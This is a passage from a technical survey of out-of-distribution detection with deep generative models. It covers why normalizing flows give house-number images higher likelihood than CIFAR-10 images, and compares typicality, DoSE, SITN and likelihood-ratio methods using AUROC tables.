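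Le Lan and Dinh conclude that density is a poor definition of an anomaly even when the model is perfect. They argue that a detector with unlimited data should give the same answer after any invertible change of coordinates, as an ideal classifier does.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reply that an input P can never produce has zero density in every coordinate system, so no change of coordinates can rank it above an ID input. Le Lan and Dinh answer that adding even slight Gaussian noise to the images makes the density positive everywhere. Practical density models also assign every image a positive density. The zero-density argument therefore applies to an ideal detector given the exact region where P is zero, but not to a threshold on a learned density.

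The choice of coordinates matters less if the model assigns probabilities to digital images instead of densities to continuous ones, because saving an image in another lossless format doesn't change its probability. The designer still has to choose what counts as a distinct image, and a probability threshold is still the best test against a Q that makes every possible image equally likely.

### A worse model that detects better

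Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to show that a better density model can be a worse detector. The ID inputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0, 1), and the OOD inputs follow N(2, 1). The density model is N(μ, 1). It fits the ID data perfectly when μ = 0, but it detects OOD inputs best as μ approaches negative infinity.

With μ = 0, inputs near zero score as the most ID. If X is an ID input and Y an OOD input, the AUROC is the probability that Y² exceeds X². The difference Y² − X² is the product of Y − X and Y + X, which are independent here and both follow a bell curve with mean 2 and variance 2. Each is positive with probability 0.921. The product is positive if both have the same sign, so

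AUROC = 0.921² + 0.079² = 0.855.

If μ is far to the left, the density falls from left to right over the whole range of the data. The AUROC is then the probability that Y exceeds X, which is 0.921. No detector can have a higher AUROC, because the likelihood ratio, e^(2x − 2), rises with x and so gives the same ranking as ordering inputs from high density to low.

The bad model wins only because its error points in a helpful direction. The next table adds a second out-distribution on the other side.

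| Mean of the model | AUROC against N(2, 1) | AUROC against N(−2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the true density) | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| −1 | 0.919 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.919 |
| Far to the left | 0.921 | 0.079 |

The models with means of −1 and 1 fit the ID data equally badly, but against N(2, 1) the model with mean −1 is nearly optimal and the model with mean 1 is no better than guessing. A designer has to know where the OOD inputs lie to choose between them. If the OOD inputs are equally likely to come from N(2, 1) and N(−2, 1), the likelihood ratio is proportional to e^(2x) + e^(−2x). This rises with distance from zero as the true density falls, so the true density is the best possible detector.

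The example therefore proves that a good fit to P doesn't guarantee the best detection of a particular Q, but not that a designer who knows nothing about Q should prefer a bad fit. Li and colleagues also write that, in general, knowing p(x) "tells us nothing" about the likelihood ratio. That is true if Q could be anything, but an assumption as weak as symmetry is enough here to make p(x) the right score.

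### The 2018 finding

Christopher Bishop proposed flagging inputs of low density in 1994. Interest revived when neural networks became able to model the density of whole images. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, tested three kinds of generative model, so called because they can also produce new images. Most of their analysis concerns Glow, a normalizing flow. A flow passes an image x through an invertible network to get a vector z with a simple known distribution, usually a bell curve, and computes

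log p(x) = log p_Z(z) + log |det ∂z/∂x|.

Here p_Z is the density of z, and the last term records how much the network stretches the space around x.

Nalisnick et al. (2019) trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and then tested it on photographs of house numbers. They measured bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 log-density divided by the number of pixel values, so a lower figure means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.464 and house numbers averaged 2.389. Over an image's 3,072 values, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits. The model therefore gave a typical house-number image about 2^3,300 times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image, although it had not been trained on any house numbers.

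Glow models trained on clothing gave handwritten digits a higher density than clothing, and those trained on celebrity faces did the same for house numbers. PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from earlier ones, failed in the same way. So did a variational autoencoder, which describes images through a smaller set of hidden variables. Averaging five Glow models didn't help. But the failure with CIFAR-10 and house numbers did not occur in reverse, as a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 a higher density. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) later reported that Glow's AUROC was 0.055 for house numbers after training on CIFAR-10 and 0.991 with the datasets swapped.

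The problem also occurs with covariate shift. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues, 2024) reports that flow likelihoods were very sensitive to added noise, but that flows assigned high likelihoods to blurred and recoloured images. Glow's average AUROC was 0.577 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.362 on a corrupted set of 200 ImageNet classes, which contains fewer kinds of noise. EEG data show the same problem, with log-likelihood having an AUROC of 0.016 on one of the alterations in Bomatter and Gouk's benchmark.

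Nalisnick and colleagues' own explanation is that house-number images have about the same average pixel values as CIFAR-10 images but vary less around them. They approximated the log-density by a quadratic curve around the shared average. Under this approximation, a version of Glow that stretches space equally everywhere should assign a higher average log-density to whichever dataset has the lower variance. To check this, they moved pixel values towards mid-grey, which raised the images' densities.

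Such a failure can occur even when the model is exact. If ID inputs follow N(0, 1) and OOD inputs have the same mean but half the standard deviation, scoring inputs by the exact ID density gives an AUROC of 0.295. With a hundred such independent features, the AUROC is practically zero, because the OOD inputs all lie much closer to the dense centre than any ID input does. Some researchers concluded that a detector should flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones, an idea called typicality. The explanations below instead concern why the density of OOD inputs is so high.

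### Estimation error

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath attribute the detection failure to estimation error, since they assume that house numbers have zero density under CIFAR-10's true distribution. They argue that a tiny error can be enough to cause the failure, which would explain why these models still produce convincing images and don't generate house numbers.

Suppose P gives equal probability to a million images and Q to a hundred others. A model matches P except that one ten-thousandth of the total probability is moved to Q's images and split equally among them. Each of Q's images now has probability 0.000001, slightly more than each of P's, so the AUROC falls from 1 to 0. Yet the model generates one of Q's images only once in ten thousand attempts on average, and the average log-probability of ID images changes only from −13.8155 to −13.8156. A developer who checked the model's samples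 or its likelihood on held-out images would hardly notice.

This works because Q has far fewer possible images than P does. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think the same may hold for real datasets, since there are many more ways to arrange the pixels of a textured image than of a smooth one.

The training objective does little to prevent such errors. Kirichenko and colleagues prove that for any bounded density and any finite training set, there is another density that has the same values at every training image and is arbitrarily high on a chosen finite set of OOD images. They build it by keeping the original density in tiny regions around the training images and moving most of the remaining probability into tiny regions around the OOD images. Both densities have the same training likelihood, so which kind a network learns depends on its design and on how training proceeds.

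### Local pixel correlations

Kirichenko and colleagues trace the error to the way flows process images. In a typical layer, the network leaves half of the pixel values, x_a, unchanged and uses them to transform the other half, x_b:

x_b → (x_b + t(x_a)) × e^(s(x_a)).

The shift t and the scale s come from a neural network, and the layer adds the sum of the values of s to the log-density. Training therefore favours large scales, but a large scale also moves z away from the centre of its bell curve unless the shift has already cancelled most of x_b. The layer therefore achieves a high density by predicting the hidden pixels accurately. Halving the typical error lets s rise by log 2, which adds about one bit per predicted pixel value.

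A flow's coupling layers often split an image's pixels into two halves that alternate like the squares of a chessboard, so the network can predict each hidden pixel from its neighbours. This works on almost any image, and it works best on large patches of one colour, which are more common in images of house numbers than in CIFAR-10 photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues found that a flow trained on images of clothing predicted the hidden pixels of handwritten digits well.

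They then made copying from neighbours harder by forcing the information used to compute s and t through a narrow layer. A flow trained on clothing now gave clothing a higher density than digits. The ranking also improved for a flow trained on faces, but that flow still gave house numbers a slightly higher density than faces.

Another experiment trained flows to give one dataset high density and another low density. The flows learned this easily, so they have the capacity to tell the datasets apart. But a flow that learned to separate CIFAR-10 from faces still gave images of house numbers about the same density as CIFAR-10 images, which suggests that the training corrected one error without changing how the flow assigns density in general.

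Replacing pixels with features helped more. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted flows to the 1,792 features of an ImageNet classifier. With house numbers as the OOD data, the AUROC rose from 0.060 to 0.733 when CIFAR-10 was the ID data and from 0.063 to 0.9999 when faces were. The features have more than half as many dimensions as the images, so high dimensionality alone can't explain the original failure. However, this detector again depends on what a classifier has learned.

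### Image complexity

Serrà and colleagues, whose work Kirichenko and colleagues discuss, found that flows give higher densities to simpler images, and proposed correcting the density for complexity. An image-compression program can supply the measure. If the program needs L(x) bits to store an image, the corrected score is

log₂ p(x) + L(x).

This score amounts to a likelihood ratio. A program that stores an image x in L(x) bits implicitly assigns it a probability of about 2^(−L(x)), so the score compares p(x) with the image's probability under a distribution Q that favours simple images. Zhang and Wischik argue in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection* that likelihood ratios are a principled detection method, not merely a fix for density-based detection. In practice, how well they work depends on how closely Q matches the inputs that arrive.

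### Low-dimensional structure

*A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (Kamkari, Ross et al., 2024) explains how a model can assign images a high density without generating them. Probability is roughly density times volume, so a region with very little volume can have a high density but a negligible probability. The paper argues that simple images occupy such regions because these images vary in fewer ways.

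Their example has three dimensions. Most of the probability forms a flat disc, with a standard deviation of σ in two directions and a much smaller one, ε, in the third. The remaining share, δ, forms a thin needle far away, with a standard deviation of σ in one direction and ε in the other two. The density at the centre of the needle is about δσ/ε times the density at the centre of the disc. If σ = 1, ε = 0.0001 and δ = 0.001, the needle is ten times as dense as the disc, but only about one in a thousand of the model's samples comes from it.

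The local intrinsic dimension at a point is the number of directions in which inputs vary near it, which is 2 for the disc and 1 for the needle. For a flow, Kamkari and colleagues estimate it by counting the directions in which small changes to z noticeably change the image. They set the threshold for a noticeable change using only ID data. Their detector flags an image if either its density or its dimension is low.

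The table gives AUROCs for flows from their experiments.

| Training data | OOD data | Density | Density corrected for complexity | Density and dimension |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.063 | 0.835 | 0.936 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.391 | 0.479 | 0.655 |
| Clothing | Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.939 | 0.951 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.771 | 0.987 |
| House numbers | Celebrity faces | 0.996 | 0.639 | 0.996 |

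A diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, showed the same pattern. When the model was trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on images of house numbers, its AUROC rose from 0.064 with density alone to 0.944 with density and dimension.

Correcting for complexity helps when the OOD images are simpler than the ID ones and hurts when they are more complex, as expected from a Q that favours simple images. The combined detector avoids this loss, but its AUROC is biased upwards. For each false-alarm rate, the AUROC uses the pair of thresholds that catches the most OOD images, and a user without OOD data couldn't identify that pair. One of the available pairs ignores dimension, so the method can't do worse than density alone by this measure.

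### What would tell the explanations apart

The explanations overlap more than the papers sometimes suggest. Kamkari and colleagues reject poor model fit as the cause, but they also assume that the true density is near zero where the model's is high. That is an estimation error, even if the region contains very little probability. They call their account complementary to Kirichenko and colleagues', which explains why the error occurs on real OOD images rather than in an arbitrary part of the input space.

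The clearest disagreement is over whether an exact density would also fail to detect OOD inputs. Kamkari and colleagues compared OOD images with a model's own samples, for which the model's density is exact by definition. A flow trained on clothing gave handwritten digits a higher density than the clothing it generated, so an exact density can fail on ordinary images. But the flow's distribution may contain peaks that the real distribution of clothing images lacks. Settling the question would require artificial images from a process with a known density. Researchers could then train a model on samples from that process and compare the learned and true densities on the same OOD images.

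Varying the amount of training data could distinguish two kinds of estimation error. Errors due to a small sample should shrink as the dataset grows, while errors due to a bias built into the network should persist for much longer. Nalisnick and colleagues didn't vary the amount of data, but their results favour a built-in bias, since the gap was present throughout training and remained after averaging over five models.

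Kirichenko and colleagues tested the local-correlation account by adding a narrow layer to the network while keeping the data fixed, and the result supports it. Their specific mechanism can't be the whole explanation, because it relies on coupling layers and PixelCNN fails without having any. PixelCNN does predict pixels from nearby ones, so the broader point about local prediction still applies. It also assigns probabilities to discrete pixel values, so the failure doesn't depend on the choice of continuous coordinates.

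Complexity and dimension are harder to separate because smooth images tend to be low in both. A useful test would be to vary only the overall brightness of a fixed pattern of random noise. The resulting images vary in a single direction, but each is hard to compress and its pixels are hard to predict from their neighbours. If models gave these images high densities, that would favour the geometric account. Low densities would favour the other two accounts, but not decisively, because Kamkari and colleagues claim only that low dimension makes a high density possible.

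Nalisnick and colleagues' greyed images provide some evidence of this kind. Moving every pixel halfway to mid-grey raises the images' density, even though the number of ways they can vary stays the same, apart from rounding. The pixels becoming easier to predict can explain this rise, but dimension in the strict sense can't. Kamkari and colleagues' estimate of dimension might still change, because it ignores directions with little variation.

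### Li and colleagues' tests of generative models

Li and colleagues tested three generative models to see whether a better fit to ID data improves detection. The first was the mixture of Gaussians behind the Mahalanobis score, fitted to a ResNet-50's features on ImageNet-1K. Replacing its fitted covariance with the identity matrix had steadily improved detection, but it also lowered the likelihood of ID test data.

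Real features don't follow bell curves closely, so none of the models compared here is the true density. As in the N(2, 1) example, the worse fit helps only against some out-distributions, in this case those that differ from the ID data mainly in high-variance directions.

In the second test, Li and colleagues trained flows of various sizes on celebrity faces and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The flows with the lowest likelihood on held-out faces were poor detectors. As the likelihood improved, the AUROC did not rise steadily and eventually fell. Held-out likelihood therefore seems a poor guide for choosing among flows. This is expected if the relevant errors are in regions that contain no ID images, because held-out ID images can't reveal them.

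The third test used the Diffusion Transformer, a much stronger image generator trained on ImageNet-1K. The score was the model's training loss, which approximates a bound on the log-density. It detected iNaturalist's wildlife photographs reasonably well but failed badly on Textures. When Li and colleagues added noise to texture images, the model often reconstructed them accurately, despite not having trained on that dataset. It had evidently learned to restore images in general, much as flows learn to predict pixels in general. The model works on a compressed code instead of the pixels, so the score doesn't directly measure a density over images.

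These experiments are evidence against the assumption that a more realistic generator will be a better detector. They are weaker evidence about how well density itself can detect out-of-distribution inputs. If ImageNet's source never produces the images in Textures, an exact density would detect them perfectly, so the Diffusion Transformer's failure is an error in that model. If the two sources overlap, even an exact density may rank some of the images wrongly.

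Other ways of training a density model can also give better results. Kamkari and colleagues' comparison includes the normalized autoencoder, which its designers built for OOD detection, with some loss of quality in the images it generates. When it was trained on CIFAR-10, its density score had an AUROC of 0.919 for detecting house numbers, compared with 0.063 for the ordinary flow. With the two datasets swapped, its AUROC was 0.948. The autoencoder needed no labels or OOD examples. Scoring images by a learned density therefore need not lead to the 2018 failure.

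## Typical sets and goodness-of-fit tests

A designer who already has an ordinary normalizing flow can keep it and change the test instead. Typicality tests flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones, because samples from a high-dimensional distribution almost never fall where its density is highest. Other tests also check properties besides density, and flag an input if it has one that samples from the model almost never have. Statisticians call this approach goodness-of-fit testing.

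### The densest point is not typical

In a standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions, each input consists of 1,000 independent numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The density is highest at the origin, where every number is zero. But the squares of the numbers average about 1, so an input's squared distance from the origin is usually close to 1,000, and its distance close to 31.6. About 99.7% of inputs lie at a distance between 29.5 and 33.7.

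The reason is that a ball of radius 31.6 around the origin has about 10^301 times the volume of one of radius 15.8. The density inside the smaller ball is at most 10^217 times higher than at a distance of 31.6, which is far too little to offset the difference in volume.

The typical set makes this precise. Let H be the entropy, here the average of −log p(x) over draws from P. For a small constant ε, the typical set contains the inputs with

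|−log p(x) − H| ≤ ε.

The typical set contains the points whose negative log-density is close to the distribution's entropy. For a standard normal in 1,000 dimensions, the gap between the two is half the absolute difference between the point's squared distance from the origin and 1,000, so the typical set is a thin shell. The gap is 500 at the origin and around 20 for an ordinary draw.

The idea comes from information theory, where it applies to long sequences of independent draws. The average of −log p(x) over such a sequence approaches H as the sequence gets longer. A single image is a sequence of one, so this result doesn't guarantee that its −log p(x) is close to H. The normal example works because its 1,000 independent coordinates act as a long sequence, but the pixels of a photograph are far from independent. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection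 with Deep Generative Models*, say they know of suitable results only for special families of distributions.

### Testing the log-likelihood in both directions

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turned the definition into a test. For a batch of M inputs, they compute

|(1/M) Σ −log p(x_m) − H|

and flag the whole batch if the result is too large. They estimate H by averaging −log p(x) over the training images. To set the threshold, they repeatedly draw batches of M held-out ID images and find the value that only 1% of those batches exceed.

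The test flags inputs whose log-densities are too high, so it detects the OOD inputs in the earlier example, whose hundred features had half the ID standard deviation.

With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of batches of two house-number images and all batches of ten, and wrongly flagged about 1% of ID batches. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, it flagged only about 20% of batches, even when each contained 150 images. For a model trained on celebrity faces, the log-likelihoods of faces and CIFAR-10 images peaked at nearly the same value, so no batch size would have helped. Nalisnick and colleagues call this a fundamental limitation of using the likelihood's distribution.

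If OOD inputs all have low densities, a two-sided test catches fewer of them than a one-sided test with the same false alarm rate, because some of its false alarms are ID inputs with high densities.

### Density-of-states estimation

A flow's log-density is the sum of two terms, one for the noise vector z and one for how much the network stretches space. An OOD image may have an unusually high value of one and an unusually low value of the other, so that their sum is ordinary. *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Morningstar, Ham and colleagues, 2020) therefore tests several statistics at once. The name comes from physics, where the density of states describes how many configurations of a system share a value such as its energy.

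Density-of-states estimation (DoSE) computes the chosen statistics for every training image and estimates how often each value occurs. With Glow, the statistics are the log-likelihood and its two terms. One version uses kernel density estimation to fit a smooth curve to the training values of each statistic. It scores a new image by adding the logarithms of the curves' heights at that image's values. An image gets a low score if its values are rare among training images, whether they are high or low.

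The table gives AUROCs for single images from Morningstar and colleagues' tests of Glow.

| Training data | OOD data | Log-likelihood | Typicality | DoSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 upside down | 0.505 | 0.501 | 0.533 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 |

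The last row shows that separating the two terms helps, so the supposedly fundamental limitation came partly from adding them together. But all three methods performed close to chance on CIFAR-100 and on upside-down photographs, which have the same colours and textures as the training images.

*SCOPED* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2025) applies a similar idea to diffusion models. It divides the squared length of the log-density's gradient by a measure of the log-density's curvature. The numerator and denominator have the same average over ID inputs, so the ratio should be close to 1 for typical inputs. Since the values vary between datasets and models, *SCOPED* again estimates how often each value occurs on ID data. It needs far fewer runs of the network than most earlier diffusion-based detectors. For the standard normal, however, the ratio is the squared distance from the origin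 divided by the number of dimensions, so it misses the same OOD inputs as the typicality test.

### The choice of statistic

In the 1,000-dimensional example, the typicality test accepts the input whose coordinates all equal 1, because it is exactly √1,000 from the origin. But the average of 1,000 standard normal numbers has a standard deviation of only 0.032, so this input's average of 1 is more than 31 standard deviations from zero. Li and colleagues make the same point with the origin, which is highly atypical by its distance but perfectly typical by its average. They see no obvious reason to prefer either statistic.

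Which test works better depends on the out-distribution. If every coordinate of an OOD input has a mean of 0.1 instead of 0, the typicality test has an AUROC of about 0.51, while a test based on the absolute value of the coordinates' average has an AUROC of about 0.97. If the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation rises to 1.1, the typicality test has an AUROC of about 0.997 and the other test about 0.53.

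Li and colleagues point out that typicality also depends on the choice of coordinates, as density does. In the earlier brightness example with p(x) = 2x, storing x² gave every image the same density, so every image is exactly typical and the test can't flag any of them.

### Does typicality explain the 2018 failure?

A typicality test can work for reasons other than the ones that motivated it. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath doubt that typicality explains why density failed to detect house numbers as out-of-distribution. The explanation requires the two distributions' supports to overlap, so that CIFAR-10's true source could in principle produce house numbers, and they find this overlap implausible.

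Their proof that no detector is perfect when supports overlap is a weaker objection, because the remaining error can be tiny. A standard normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions has the same support as one with half the standard deviation, yet distance from the origin separates samples from the two almost perfectly.

They also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. For sequences of 100 independent entries, each of which is 1 with probability 75% and otherwise 0, the all-ones sequence is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 ones. Yet the typical set contains the sequences with 75 ones and excludes the all-ones sequence. Replacing one of the 75-ones sequences with the all-ones sequence gives a set that is the same size and slightly more probable. If the reason for using the typical set is that it is small and holds nearly all the probability, there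 is more reason to use the new set.

So these two properties can't justify flagging the all-ones sequence, but knowledge of likely faults can. The source produces all ones in about three of every 10 trillion readings. If a stuck sensor would produce it in one of every million, the likelihood ratio is about 3 million, and a detector should flag the sequence. No ordinary fault favours one particular arrangement of 75 ones and 25 zeros, so there is no similar reason to flag a sequence of that kind.

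Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath think typicality tests succeed by correcting for estimation error. If a model wrongly gives smooth images a very high density, their log-likelihoods will be far from the training average, and a two-sided test will flag them, even if the true density of those images is low.

Models can have dense regions that they almost never sample from. Nalisnick and colleagues note that a model trained on images of clothing gave an all-black image the highest density of any input tested, but never generated one. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for images that diffusion models give very high densities. They often found blurry images or cartoon-like drawings, which ordinary sampling doesn't produce and the training data didn't contain. These findings are about the models' distributions, but the dispute is about the distributions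 that the data come from.

Wang and colleagues defend the gap between typical and dense regions as an explanation. They fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to CIFAR-10's pixels. With house numbers as the OOD data, its density had an AUROC of 0.02, so the failure isn't peculiar to deep networks. They then built a better test from the same distribution. It predicts each pixel value from earlier ones by a weighted sum and keeps the prediction errors, which should be uncorrelated for ID images. If ρ_l is the correlation between errors l places apart and d is the number of pixel values, the statistic is

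d Σ_l ρ_l².

This white-noise test raised the AUROC from 0.02 to 0.95. Wang and colleagues conclude that a failed density test doesn't prove that the model is wrong. But a single bell-shaped distribution is a poor model of photographs, so estimation error could explain its failure equally well.

Wang and colleagues also tested a source whose density was known, at least approximately. They treated a variational autoencoder trained on CIFAR-10 as the true source and made outliers by setting half of its hidden variables to zero. The true model gave these outliers higher densities, so exact densities can fail to detect outliers in images as well as in bell curves. However, the outliers were designed to lie near the dense centre, and there is no evidence that house numbers relate to CIFAR-10's real source in the same way. Wang and colleagues say it is difficult to reach a definitive conclusion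 about real outliers.

Both accounts predict that two-sided tests will do better than density on house numbers, so good benchmark results aren't evidence for one account over the other. Estimation error is the more plausible explanation of the house-number results, because it doesn't require a source of animal and vehicle photographs to produce house numbers.

### Signal in the Noise

The most developed of these tests is Signal in the Noise (SITN), which did best on the altered EEG recordings. *The Signal in the Noise* (Bomatter, Geary and Gouk, 2026) uses a continuous flow, which gradually transforms noise into an image. Training mixes a noise vector Z with a training image X in the proportions 1 − t and t, where t runs from 0 to 1. A network learns to predict the direction X − Z from the mixture. Following the predicted directions from t = 0 to t = 1 turns noise into an image, and following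 them backwards turns an image into a noise vector z.

If the flow is exact, it maps ID images to noise vectors that follow a standard normal distribution. For one small colour image, the vector's 3,072 coordinates then behave like independent draws from the same bell curve. This gives the test a large sample from a single input, whereas the original typicality test often needed a batch.

The first check is whether the coordinates follow the bell curve. SITN sorts them from smallest to largest and computes the Anderson-Darling statistic. With D coordinates, and z_(i) as the i-th smallest, it is

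−D − Σ_i [(2i − 1)/D] [ln Φ(z_(i)) + ln(1 − Φ(z_(D+1−i)))].

It is large if the coordinates have the wrong mean, spread or shape, and it gives extra weight to differences in the tails.

Sorting discards the order of the coordinates, so a second check tests that order for patterns. A Fourier transform splits the noise vector into waves of different frequencies, and the power spectrum gives the strength of each. For independent noise, the standard deviation of these strengths divided by their mean is about 1. A repeating pattern concentrates the power in a few frequencies, which raises this ratio.

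The two checks detect different faults. Multiplying ordinary noise by 1.2 doesn't change the ratio but raises the Anderson-Darling statistic. Sorting ordinary noise in ascending order doesn't change the Anderson-Darling statistic but concentrates the power at low frequencies.

Finally, SITN compares each of the two statistics with its values on held-out ID images and takes the larger quantile as the score. If the first statistic exceeds 70% of its held-out values and the second exceeds 98%, the score is 0.98. A higher score means more OOD, so one unusually high statistic is enough to make an input look suspicious.

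### Results on other datasets and damaged images

Bomatter and colleagues compared SITN with three other scores computed from the same flows. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Training data | OOD data | Log-likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | Celebrity faces | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
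| House numbers | Celebrity faces | 0.999 | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Celebrity faces | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| Celebrity faces | House numbers | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

SITN was best on five of the six pairs, but it was far from reliable at telling faces from CIFAR-10 images. DoSE scored much lower than in its original evaluation, where it had an AUROC of 0.973 on house numbers and 0.976 on faces after training on CIFAR-10. The two evaluations used different generative models, so the ranking of these tests may depend on which model supplies the statistics.

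They also tested the CIFAR-10 flow on 19 kinds of image corruption. The next table gives some of the AUROCs.

| Corruption | Log-likelihood | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.65 | 0.97 |
| Motion blur | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| Fog | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Changed contrast | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
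| Average of 19 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.85 |

SITN had the best average and never scored below 0.60. It was the worst of the four at detecting added Gaussian noise, which lowers the density so much that a simple threshold can detect it.

The flow has trouble turning large areas of constant colour into ordinary noise. Even for ID images, it leaves a visible patch in the noise vector, and the Anderson-Darling statistic then flags the image. A CIFAR-10 photograph of an aeroplane against a clear sky could cause a false alarm for this reason. Bomatter and colleagues suspect that the network's design causes the problem. Many of the house numbers with the highest Anderson-Darling statistics also had plain backgrounds, so the same flaw may account for some of the correct detections.

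Even so, SITN depended much less on image complexity than the other scores did. In the house-number test, most of the 150 images that typicality ranked as most OOD were simple CIFAR-10 images with very high likelihoods, while SITN's top 150 were mostly house numbers.

### When OOD inputs produce ordinary noise

Bomatter and colleagues justify SITN by noting that an exact flow preserves probability, so if P almost never produces a certain group of images, the standard normal almost never produces the corresponding noise vectors. But those vectors may still look ordinary. For example, a ball of radius 1 around an ordinary noise vector has practically no probability in 3,072 dimensions, yet both of SITN's statistics are nearly the same throughout the ball because every vector in it differs only slightly from the centre. An out-distribution confined to the corresponding images would therefore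 pass SITN's test.

This is an instance of the theorem that every score has some out-distributions it cannot detect. It matters in practice if new kinds of object also produce ordinary noise, and the theory behind SITN gives no general reason to expect otherwise.

SITN's score also depends on which flow the designer trains. Rotating all the noise vectors by the same amount leaves their standard normal distribution unchanged, so two flows that differ only by such a rotation give every image the same density. But the rotation can turn a noise vector whose coordinates all equal 1 into one with ordinary-looking coordinates, which changes the score. The method therefore relies on real networks producing patterns its statistics can detect when given unfamiliar images, such as the checkerboards detected in some house numbers using the power spectrum.

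ID data alone is enough to limit SITN's false alarms, but limiting missed detections requires assumptions about Q. SITN analyses one case, in which OOD images produce normally distributed noise with the wrong standard deviation. The Anderson-Darling statistic suits that case, but the best statistic for it is the length of z, which the typicality test uses. SITN suggests adding other statistics in future. Each addition would let the test cover more alternatives but, at a fixed false-alarm rate, would make it somewhat less sensitive to the ones it already covers.

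### New datasets or new classes

SITN's image results cover images from other datasets and damaged images. Like the EEG benchmark, they don't include a new class from the same source, so they don't show whether SITN would detect an unfamiliar animal photographed with the usual camera.

Differences between datasets can be very superficial. Bomatter and colleagues mention a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against celebrity faces was 0.999 when its designers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, which made them blurry, and 0.502 when they shrank the faces instead. Wang and colleagues drew a similar lesson from their white-noise test, which did well on standard benchmarks using only weighted sums of pixels.

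They therefore built a benchmark closer to new-class detection, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data and CIFAR-100 as the OOD data, after removing vehicles and all animals except insects from CIFAR-100. The two datasets' shared origin reduces differences in image quality. The white-noise test had an AUROC of 0.60 with weighted sums of pixels and 0.58 with a deep model that predicts pixels in order. Applying the test to the reconstruction errors of a variational autoencoder raised the AUROC to 0.84.

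That is the best evidence here that a goodness-of-fit test can detect new classes. But when Wang and colleagues used artificial images with smaller differences in content, no test was consistently best. Classifiers also detect new classes well. The softmax baseline had an AUROC of 0.88 for CIFAR-10 on a harder set of near OOD photographs, which included CIFAR-100's animals and vehicles.

### Likelihood ratios with a stand-in for Q

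A designer can start with an out-distribution and derive the statistic from it, instead of choosing a statistic and then finding out which out-distributions it suits. In this approach, which Zhang and Wischik call the OOD proxy framework, the designer chooses a distribution q̂ as a stand-in for the unknown Q and scores each input by p(x)/q̂(x). If q̂ matches Q, this is the best possible score by the Neyman-Pearson lemma. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) describes the stand-in as a way to include a person's subjective understanding of OOD data.

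Many existing detectors fit the framework, including some whose designers didn't think of them as likelihood ratios.

| Stand-in for Q | How to build it | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Treat every input as equally likely | The density alone |
| Other images | Train a second model on a broad collection | How much better the ID model fits the image |
| Background | Train a second model on ID images with randomly altered pixels | Structure that the alterations destroy |
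| Compressor | Convert an image's compressed size into a probability | Density after allowing for simplicity |
| Local model | Train a model that sees only small areas of ID images | Structure beyond neighbouring pixels |
| Ambiguous ID images | Make images with uncertain labels more common | The classifier's certainty |

Dividing the full model's density by the local model's can help even when p(x) is badly wrong, because errors the two models share cancel. Suppose the full model gives a house number a log-density 3,300 bits higher than a CIFAR-10 image's because the house number's pixels are easier to predict from their neighbours. If the local model gives the house number a log-density 3,400 bits higher for the same reason, the log-ratio is 100 bits higher for the CIFAR-10 image.

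Typicality also fits this description, with a stand-in that resembles the training source but produces more images of unusually high or low log-likelihood. It is hard to think of a camera fault or a new kind of object that would behave this way. A stand-in based on a broad collection of photographs is at least a guess about which images might arrive.

A plausible guess doesn't guarantee a good detector. In Morningstar and colleagues' tests with Glow, the background ratio had an AUROC of 0.064 for CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the same as density alone. They suspect the method works better with models that predict pixels in order than with the ones they used. Results for the compressor conflict more sharply. With celebrity faces as the ID data and house numbers as the OOD data, Wang and colleagues report an AUROC of 1.00, while Bomatter and colleagues report 0.077. The two groups used different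 generative models, and an error in p(x) that the stand-in doesn't share remains in the ratio.

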